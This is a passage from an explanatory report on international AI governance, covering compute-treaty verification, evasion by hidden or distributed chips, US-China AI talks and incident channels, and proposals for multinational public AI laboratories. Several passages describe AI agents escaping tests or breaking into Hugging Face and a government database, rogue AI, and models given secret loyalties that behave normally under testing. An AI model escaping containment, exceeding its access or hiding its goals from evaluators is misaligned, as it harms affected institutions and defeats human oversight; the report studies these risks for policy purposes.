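Inspectors could limit what they learn by looking only at patterns in electricity use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from these patterns with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

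Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run a chatbot but would be inefficient at training a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, and some methods already need only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

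### Devices on and beside the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on technology and three on people. The technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

Features inside a chip could give the most complete record of its work, by counting its operations or keeping a protected log of the programs it runs. The H100 already has counters for operations, but they were meant for finding faults, and the chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. A state with a specialised laboratory could also alter chips physically. Ansari considers this implausible for thousands of chips, because someone would have to alter each one individually. A hidden flaw inserted by a government at the factory would be more dangerous,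 since it could affect every chip.

For this reason Ansari recommends a standard like the one for nuclear seals. Tampering with the chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find, but it doesn't have to be impossible.

Taps and sensors would help monitor existing chips. A tap copies the data that passes between chips and checks it against the owner's declaration. A power sensor checks whether the electricity used matches the declared work. Both countries could examine the devices before installation, so neither would have to trust the chipmaker. The tap could expose almost everything a company does, so it would have to analyse the data on site and report only whether the declaration was true. A sensor would reveal less, but its readings would be easier to explain away.

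Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one device of this kind in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The device would sit in a sealed case with the chip, monitor what the chip does, and disable the chip if anyone broke into the case.

### Asking people

A secret project needs researchers, technicians, builders and suppliers, and any of them may talk. Interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence are the three layers of verification that depend on people. They can reveal hidden chips, false records or banned research, even in places where no inspector has thought to look.

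The MIRI draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented someone from reporting a violation, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. The value of these protections depends on how many people know about a banned project. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure within the year, while one with 20 people has an 18% chance. A government could also choose loyal staff, coach them before interviews or threaten their families.

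People can give away more than inspectors need to know. An engineer who reports an illegal training run may also reveal military plans, and an inspector may use an interview to gather trade secrets. The draft therefore lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews, which protects secrets but makes it harder for the researcher to speak freely.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The last row of the table covers people instead of hardware and draws on the six-layer study.

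| Method | Main secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and trade records | Who buys chips, and how many | Trade records now; register near-term |
| Chips that report their location | Where companies and armed forces keep chips | Near-term in software; secure hardware needs research |
| Power monitoring | Size and activity of facilities | Now for large sites; near-term for identifying AI |
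| Inspections | Equipment and layout | Now |
| Repeating declared work | Code, data and models | Needs research |
| Secure monitoring devices beside chips | Data passing between chips | Needs research |
| Counters inside chips | The amount and type of work | Needs research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Now, but with uncertain results |

Governments can already look for chips and count them, but they are much less able to find out what a rival's chips are doing without seeing its secrets. Counters inside chips might take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread, so the whole process might take at least five and a half years. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 420-fold in that time. By then China may also make enough advanced chips to weaken any system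 that relies on a few factories.

An early treaty would therefore depend on on-site inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and the MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. This is feasible, but it makes the treaty's first years the most intrusive and expensive.

### Could a state still cheat?

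The hardest case is a government that hides chips on a military base. Supporters of the treaty reply that a cheating government would have to evade several methods at once. If each of the six layers had an independent 25% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%. That would be slightly above the 78% required in the two-state example in which a lone racer expects lasting dominance.

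But the layers are less independent against a hidden site, because nobody can attach a tap or a sensor to a chip they haven't found, and older chips lack the new security features. If only the three layers that depend on people remain, the chance of detection falls to 58%. The treaty would then hold only if governments did not expect cheating to bring them lasting dominance. MIRI's researchers think that leaders who understood superintelligence would see it as a danger to themselves rather than a prize, but inspectors cannot verify this.

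A cheat could also divide 10,000 chips among 625 sites of 16, each too small to require registration. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One such project combined its results only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in under three minutes. The connections would therefore be idle most of the time and might attract little attention.

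The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are, and bans research that would improve training spread across sites. These rules make the scheme illegal but don't help anyone detect it. The main practical defence is to track chip sales, since somebody would have to acquire all 10,000 chips. It is also unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. Mueller, the most sceptical critic Ansari discusses, argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require control over all such computing. This argument goes too far while frontier training still needs huge numbers of specialised chips, but it would become more convincing if that changed.

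### Who watches the researchers and the enforcers?

The limits on research may be harder to accept than the limits on chips. Governments would track where AI researchers worked, interview them and place auditors in some organisations. They could punish people for teaching or publishing ideas. The United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in private, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether this is compatible with free speech.

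Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions would affect relatively few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. They argue that most would obey the law and that a ban on publishing and funding would slow the rest. This is plausible for work that needs large teams and many chips. It is much less plausible for a new approach that a few people could develop on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such work would be hard to detect. The treaty could impose heavy surveillance on the people who are easiest to find and still fail to prevent the most dangerous discovery.

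The treaty would also give governments a list of all large AI clusters and the power to shut them down. A ruler could use that power against a political opponent's company, or to keep AI for the state alone. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger is greater without a treaty, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a good argument against an unrestrained race, but it is less persuasive against the conditional treaty, which would also restrain a race but would need less control over small clusters and no general ban on research.

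Technology that verifies compliance can become a means of coercion. If chips need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. The United States would hold most of that power at first, because its companies design most of the chips. Engineers could set up the licensing so that several governments must agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

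## Talks between the United States and China

The MIRI draft treaty would start with the United States and China because an agreement between them could cover most frontier AI. By the UN panel's figures, the two countries had 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from both countries and found similar concerns about matters such as transparency and reliability. By early December 2026, however, the two governments had made only modest written commitments on AI. They had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and had agreed to talk about AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Neither had promised the other to limit what its companies build.

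### Why each side distrusts the other

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. American officials say this keeps powerful chips away from China's armed forces, while Chinese officials see it as an attempt to hold back their country's development. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but by November 2026 new American curbs on AI chips were straining relations again, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Such unpredictable supply gives China good reason to build its own chip industry, which will eventually weaken the controls.

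A newer dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost only $10,000 at $10 per million tokens. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

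Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

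This disagreement affects any deal on the pace of development. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy, though they would also narrow the gap with the leaders. If they depend on it only a little, the United States could lose its lead by slowing down alone. American officials would like to know how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, but the companies have no reason to tell them.

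Military use adds to the distrust because neither country can show that its systems are safe without revealing how they work. China's state broadcaster, CCTV (2026), highlighted a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst whose chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely at the analyst's report and found that AI had helped to write it. The officer's review prevented the mistake, but only after other people had accepted the chatbot's claim.

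### What the governments have put in writing

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, covering the technology's risks and global governance, according to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026). That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was a statement of principle and gave neither country a way to check the other's nuclear command systems.

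*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested using the Lima statement as the basis for official talks on military AI. But the two governments held no formal dialogue on AI for two years, as Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua University noted in Foreign Policy. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced it as a formal outcome, but Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

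After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments published texts with nearly identical three-sentence passages on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promises the exchange "by" November. Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the officials who would respond.

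The vagueness is partly due to a lack of time. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to CCTV, that the two sides had very little time, mainly explained their positions and concerns, and planned to take up specific issues in November.

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's text uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious about more important claims that only one government has reported.

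The main example is the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

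*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower agreement than Bessent does, under which AI should not launch major strikes by itself, and adds that neither side has explained how this would work. Bessent's version could rule out the automatic guns that both navies use to shoot down incoming missiles, because a person may not have time to approve each shot. The narrower version would allow those guns, but it would also allow an AI system to choose targets for smaller attacks.

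| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | Reported by one side or by others |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | | China announced an AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue, further exchange, incident channel | White House: agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | | Bessent: humans always involved in military decisions that use AI |

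### What an incident channel could do

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and disrupted hospitals in China, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. Washington could use the channel to explain that the agent had escaped, how to block it, and what the company was doing to stop it.

Beijing could doubt a US denial of having ordered the attack, since a government that had ordered it would say the same. The message would be more convincing if it came before China noticed the damage and included technical details that Chinese engineers could check. A government can do neither if it doesn't know what happened. In July, even OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, which the United States mostly lacks at the federal level.

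CCTV compares the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, a link for written messages that opened in 1963 after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood that the AI channel was already operating. A hotline works only if both sides use it, and China has refused military contact with the United States during past disputes. In August 2022 it cancelled regular military talks after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

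*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would adapt some of the same military channels. It would add groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and a joint review after each incident. Engineers who already know one another might keep talking after ministers break off contact, though Beijing could order them to stop.

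The two sides also need to agree on what to report. Yuyuan Tantian notes that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". It also suggests that Americans worry more about catastrophe and Chinese officials more about concrete harm from AI in everyday use. A Chinese official might therefore expect a warning about a dangerous chatbot, while an American might expect one only about an escaped agent. The difference may be shrinking, since Xiao reports that the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai now speak publicly about preparing for highly general AI and assessing its safety.

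### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, released a paper on how the two countries could check each other's promises. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from past cooperation, examines how to turn a broad goal into a specific claim that can be checked, and discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Its twelve authors, who come from China, the United States and Europe, speak for neither government and stress that the methods vary in maturity.

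The goal "developers should test dangerous models before using them" is too vague to check, because it doesn't specify which models are dangerous, which tests count or what "using" means. A checkable version might be that from January to June, company X gave every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP an agreed cyberattack test before connecting it to the internet. This covers much less than the original goal, because it leaves out smaller models and other dangers. A company could also meet it even if a model did alarmingly well on the test, so a second claim would have to cover what happens then.

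For oversight, auditors whom both governments accept could read the company's test records and question its staff. If the company listed 40 models but had not run the test on 4 of them, auditors who checked 10 at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 4. If the company had left those 4 off the list, the auditors would find none of them, however many records they read.

A company could prove mathematically that the model it connects to the internet is the one that was tested. Before the test, it would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's parameters. If the model it later connects to the internet has the same fingerprint, the two are identical. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the parameters, so the company can keep them secret. But it cannot show that the test was good or that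 the company has no other models.

Infrastructure means the chips, networks and buildings. Monitoring devices in the data centre could record the fingerprint of every large model the chips load and when it first connects to the internet. This would expose the 4 missing models if they ran there, but not if they ran on hidden chips elsewhere. Each approach covers a weakness in another, and together they would make the claim fairly hard to fake at declared sites. The auditors are available now, but the monitoring devices still need research.

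Both countries would have to trust that those devices were not spying on the country under inspection or giving the inspectors false information. Arms-control researchers have suggested building many identical copies and letting the inspectors choose at random which copy to install and which to take apart. Shih and colleagues want the two countries to do this kind of research in ways that both can trust.

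One encouraging precedent is the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests. For years they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with new verification rules. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss this experiment and conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable subjects for cooperation, because they carry less risk of spreading dangerous abilities or secrets.

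In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material and verifying arms control. The programme ended around 1999, after American allegations that China had stolen warhead designs. The distillation dispute could stop joint work on AI in the same way.

### Threats or small steps

Verification is useful only if both countries want an agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal on pacing AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The most obvious target is the supply of AI chips.

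In a variation on the earlier two-state example, China values an open race at 1 and a deal that keeps it in second place at 0.5, so it refuses the deal. The United States could threaten restrictions that would cut the value of racing to 0.25, or offer chips that would raise the value of the deal to 1.5. Either would make China sign.

Keeping the deal is another matter. As before, undetected cheating pays 4, and detected cheating leads back to the race. If the deal is worth *r* and the race is worth *w*, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

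*p* ≥ (4 − *r*) ÷ (4 − *w*),

where *p* is the chance of detection.

| American approach | Value of the deal (*r*) | Value of the race (*w*) | Required chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 93% |
| Offer only | 1.5 | 1 | 83% |
| Threat and offer | 1.5 | 0.25 | 67% |

With these numbers, a threat alone gets China to sign but leaves it with a strong incentive to cheat. Combining the threat with an offer works much better, because China would then have something to lose. But once China has received a large number of chips, a threat to cut off the supply deters it less.

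China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, and suspended them after a trade truce with the United States. The September 2026 text extends trade arrangements from that truce, so new American restrictions could put those arrangements at risk. The United States' negotiating position does not seem to be getting stronger, either. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in 2026.

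The bigger obstacle to Goldstein and Salib's plan is that it needs an American president who wants the deal. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An American threat to make China slow down would not be very credible when the US government has not agreed to slow its own companies.

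Others would begin with modest technical exchanges. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would improve its own safety work by learning from the other, without adopting matching rules. The two countries might share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models, while Chinese regulators have years of practice with compulsory registration and testing. Preventing terrorists from misusing AI is another candidate for early cooperation, and Xiao told Yuyuan Tantian that it serves China's interests.

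These exchanges could succeed without much trust, because each side benefits even if the other never limits anything. There is less evidence that they lead to broader agreements. No second meeting took place in the two years after Geneva. The nuclear experiment of 1988 did help bring a treaty into force, but the United States and the Soviet Union had signed that treaty 14 years earlier and already wanted a way to verify it, so the technical work removed an obstacle to an agreement rather than creating the wish for one.

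Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, both countries might agree to stop a training run if the model tried to copy itself to outside computers. Each would still need to know that the other had seen the warning sign and stopped, so the pact would depend on the same unfinished verification methods.

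The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, combines the two approaches. It wants the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. It also wants the United States to use the official dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare for verification. Preparing for verification makes sense under either theory, because it takes years and neither threats nor goodwill can replace it. Extending the lead is more likely to backfire, since an ever-growing American lead would leave China close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

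### China's proposed organisation

China has also looked for partners elsewhere by proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization. It would aim to promote cooperation on innovation, help poorer countries that lack AI, and align rules and technical standards more closely. China offered to work out the arrangements with any country willing to join. The proposal included no inspectors or penalties, so the organisation would resemble a development agency and standards forum much more than the IAEA.

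A second source of help is welcome to a country with few chips or engineers. Competition between China and the United States might lead both to offer cheaper models and better training, and a country that dislikes one side's terms could turn to the other. An organisation in Shanghai could also go ahead while UN votes remain divided.

Rival bodies are more harmful when they set safety rules. If one requires a strict test and the other an easy one, governments can join the second and still claim to meet an international standard. Neither body could verify the conduct of a great power that stayed outside it. The existing network of AI safety institutes has a similar gap, since China was not among its ten founding members. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two sides are moving further apart. They could limit the damage by accepting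 each other's test results and using the same form for incident reports, without either having to join the other's organisation.

### What a two-country deal leaves out

Other countries hold the remaining 10% of computing power in the largest clusters, which is enough to build capable models, particularly as the compute needed for a given ability falls. The French company Mistral, for example, released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026. A deal that slowed only American and Chinese companies would give investors and researchers a reason to move elsewhere. The two countries could respond by denying chips to everyone else, but they would need help from Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

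A channel between Washington and Beijing would also leave other countries without its warnings. It would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the narrow deal on incidents, the coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's processes might eventually connect. The simplest link would be a rule that a warning sent through the channel also goes to any other country in danger, though both governments might leave out details that revealed weaknesses in their own systems.

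Poorer countries have further reasons for concern. The United States and China could agree on limits that preserve their own lead, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. They could also settle their dispute over chips and leave other countries to buy whatever chips remained.

Such a deal would also not protect people from their own governments. Both countries could keep every promise about human control and still use AI to watch or manipulate their citizens, because control by a small group of officials is still human control. Inspectors who found that a ruler had used the most advanced models to silence opponents might have no violation to report.

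## A network of public laboratories run by democracies

A deal between the United States and China could leave the most advanced AI under the control of two governments. Yoshua Bengio proposed spreading that control more widely in his essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Journal of Democracy, 2023). Several democracies would fund non-profit laboratories to build AI that defends people against dangerous AI. The laboratories would share their work with one another, and no single government or company would run them.

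### A plan for when regulation fails

Bengio also recommends regulation and safety research. The laboratories are his "Plan B", because some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners, and criminals will ignore the rules. He worries about a "rogue AI", a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person chose them. It might, for example, coordinate millions of computer viruses in ways no human team could. People would then need AI at least as capable to stop it.

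He wants several laboratories so that if one lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of similar ability to fight it. If a single laboratory were far ahead and its AI went rogue, no other system could match it.

But more laboratories mean more chances of an accident. Suppose that each of five laboratories has an independent 2% chance of producing a rogue AI. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The network is then safer than a single laboratory only if the other laboratories can contain a rogue AI more than about 79% of the time, which would bring the remaining risk below 2%. They might manage this if the AI attacked with a computer virus, since defenders can repair software within hours, but an engineered disease would be much harder to contain because making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

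Sharing also makes the laboratories more likely to make the same mistakes, since a training method with a hidden flaw could spread to all five. Bengio wants them to pursue different approaches, which would help, but they would be under pressure to copy whichever worked best.

The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret, because a criminal or rogue AI that read about a defence could design an attack to get around it. They would also withhold discoveries that make AI more capable, but would share safe applications in fields such as medicine.

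The laboratories would be non-profit because investors would press them for sales. An AI that cannot act by itself is safer than an agent but has fewer commercial uses, so a company would be tempted to build the agent. A company would also hide its discoveries from competitors, which could put one laboratory far ahead of the rest.

A government that funds a laboratory may want to use its AI against foreign rivals or opponents at home. Bengio therefore proposes that democracies negotiate the funding together and forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set the rules and might pool computing power. It would be linked to the United Nations or a similar body, partly to share safety methods with countries outside the group.

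The ban on seeking military dominance would be hard to enforce. An AI that can find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can find similar flaws in a rival's power grid. The laboratories would also work closely with members' security agencies to deploy the defences, and those agencies have other aims.

### What changed in 2025

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, treats misuse, power concentration and loss of control as three separate catastrophic risks. In 2023 he wrote mainly about misuse and rogue AI, and treated concentrated power largely as something to avoid when defending against them. Giving all three risks equal standing exposes a conflict, because keeping advanced AI away from terrorists means letting fewer people have it, which gives those people more power.

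In his December essay, Bengio proposes managing advanced AI as a global public good. In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that people can use without leaving less for others. Protection from a rogue AI fits this definition, so each country will be tempted to let others pay for it. Access to a model does not fit, because its owner can cut people off, but Bengio uses the term more broadly. In slides from 2025, he argues that markets and national competition alone cannot manage AI this powerful, and calls for treaties backed by verification technology.

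Bengio also shifted his technical emphasis. In 2023 he admitted that nobody knew how to build a defensive AI that was guaranteed not to go rogue itself. In Time's *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks*, he writes that developers should make AI safe by design instead of fixing it after dangerous abilities appear. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to work on this.

That November he also joined 28 others in proposing a more ambitious plan. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These countries have considerable AI talent and computing power, but too little to keep up with the United States and China on their own. The paper argues that they must otherwise either depend on foreign AI or fall behind by avoiding it.

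A 2026 incident illustrates the danger of dependence. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company disabled both models for every customer within hours.

The *Blueprint* lists stronger armed forces and an advantage for domestic companies among the benefits of a joint laboratory. A country can strengthen its army without dominating anyone, so this doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 ban. But governments that fund a laboratory to gain military and economic advantages will press it to deliver them, and the 2023 design was meant to keep out that pressure.

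### Could the middle powers build it?

By Abecassis and colleagues' count, the G7 countries other than the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for treaty inspections, the other G7 countries' chips would together take about a year to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Belfield expects a leading training run to need between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP around 2028.

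The EU plans five large AI data centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, the five centres together could finish the same run in 58 days, but one alone would need more than nine months. A European laboratory would therefore have to train models efficiently across borders or build a much larger site, and it would still depend on American chips.

Cost is another obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at $480 million in 2025 and project $6.6 billion by 2028, assuming 2.4-fold annual growth. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses 3.5-fold annual growth, which would give almost $21 billion in 2028 from the same starting point. A group of rich countries could afford either sum, but the laboratory would need a new model regularly, and having five independent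 laboratories would multiply the cost.

The *Blueprint* is optimistic about recruiting staff because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes Europeans and Canadians who already work in California, so it counts researchers who might have a reason to move and doesn't estimate how many would.

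### One joint project

Other proposals would put frontier development into a single project. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. The consortium would develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else in the world from doing so, but companies could still build narrow systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to work out how to make such a ban politically possible.

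Belfield proposes a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies, alongside the inspection agency and chip agreement described earlier. He models it on the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with allies who shared the costs and got some of the work. The US government would make the final decisions, and the computers would be in the United States. Allies could object or withdraw, and they would have some bargaining power because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

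The partnership would begin with one trial model. If that went well, the partnership would get priority in buying the newest chips, and perhaps eventually become their only buyer. Companies would receive older chips once the partnership had moved to newer ones. They would therefore lack the hardware to build frontier models, though no law would ban them from doing so.

Europe's official plans are more modest. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in early 2026. It would be a non-profit with public and private funding, open to countries outside the EU. CFG wants it to focus on reliable AI and to avoid making decisions by consensus, which has slowed earlier European projects.

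| Proposal | Members | Control | Secrecy | Who may build frontier AI outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | A group of democracies | Independent laboratories under shared rules | Shares defensive methods only among the laboratories | Others, subject to regulation |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Any state that signs | Members collectively | Very high | Nobody |
| Belfield's partnership | United States, allies and companies | US government, after consulting the others | High enough to resist foreign spies | Others at first; eventually perhaps nobody with the newest chips |
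| *Blueprint* laboratory | Middle powers | Appointed managers, overseen by members | Shares findings with members and protects trade secrets | Anyone |
| European Frontier AI Initiative | France, Germany, the Commission and partners | Public-private non-profit | Not settled; CFG urges strong security | Anyone |

Belfield ranks his partnership above a private or purely national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. The ranking is his own judgement, and it depends on the US government wanting partners. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* also compares a coalition of democracies with a UN-led project, and points out that the case for any of these plans depends on what would realistically happen without it.

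### When safety rules concentrate power

Governments could reduce misuse and accidents by licensing a few builders of advanced AI and prohibiting everyone else. In 2023 Bengio warned that such licences, and limits on openly releasing powerful models, could give the people running those few laboratories "dangerously excessive power". The Multinational AGI Consortium takes this approach furthest. Belfield acknowledges that his partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, though he notes that rising costs are already concentrating the industry.

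*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst outcome, in which a leader uses AI to replace the soldiers and officials who could defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, for example, some of the soldiers sent to parliament held back, and within hours lawmakers voted to end it.

The three researchers describe several ways AI could remove this check. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him instead of the law. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served one person at critical moments. If that model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Or a small group could keep the best model to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems and design weapons, while its opponents had nothing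 comparable.

They propose rules forbidding AI to help anyone seize power illegally, and want developers to train models to refuse such requests. Because a person inside the laboratory could remove that training, they also call for security against insiders and for outside audits that look for secret loyalties. They want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, so that no group has exclusive access.

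A multinational laboratory could make some of these safeguards easier. A secret loyalty in its model could persist only if staff from several countries missed or concealed it, and an auditor from one member country would be less afraid of another member's government. But if all the members relied on one model, an undetected loyalty would affect them all. Bengio's network reduces that danger as long as the laboratories actually build different systems.

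A laboratory could keep a model's weights on its own computers and let parliaments, courts, opposition parties and journalists use the model through an online service. That would stop a government from being the only user, with much less risk of theft than if everyone received a copy. The laboratory could still cut these users off, so they would need a legal right to the service, and the service would need to run on computers in more than one country.

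### Racing, leaks and the countries left out

Bengio's network might add more competitors to the race. Its AI must match the most capable rogue system, so the laboratories have to keep up with the frontier, and any discovery that leaked would speed up everyone else. Releasing no commercial products would remove one reason to hurry, but not the fear of falling behind. The network would differ most clearly from the companies if it concentrated on AI that advises and checks but doesn't act by itself. Nobody yet knows whether such an AI could defend people against an agent that acts much faster than they do.

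Leaks are a serious problem for any joint laboratory. In 2024, Belfield reported that no leading AI company had good enough security to stop organised criminals or dishonest insiders, let alone foreign intelligence services. Protection against spies might require intrusive background checks, windowless offices and a ban on personal phones, which would put off some potential recruits. A network is harder to protect than a single site because spies could target the weakest laboratory. Bengio calls for secrecy in his essay but does not explain how to achieve it.

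Excluding non-democracies reduces the risk of theft, but it could frighten them. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* warns that any state or coalition with a decisive lead in AI would threaten everyone else's existence, which could tempt rivals to attack first. Belfield replies that an alliance would find it harder than one country to plan an attack in secret, because its leaders would have to persuade the other members. He also suggests that the partnership could show rivals edited safety results and eventually accept inspections.

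China would have reason to doubt Bengio's ban on seeking dominance, because the laboratories' secrecy would prevent it from checking whether they complied. His plan would share safety methods through the UN, but the plan would still need inspections like those discussed for a treaty. Excluded countries are also forming their own groups. According to Tech Policy Press's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026.

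### If a member stops being democratic
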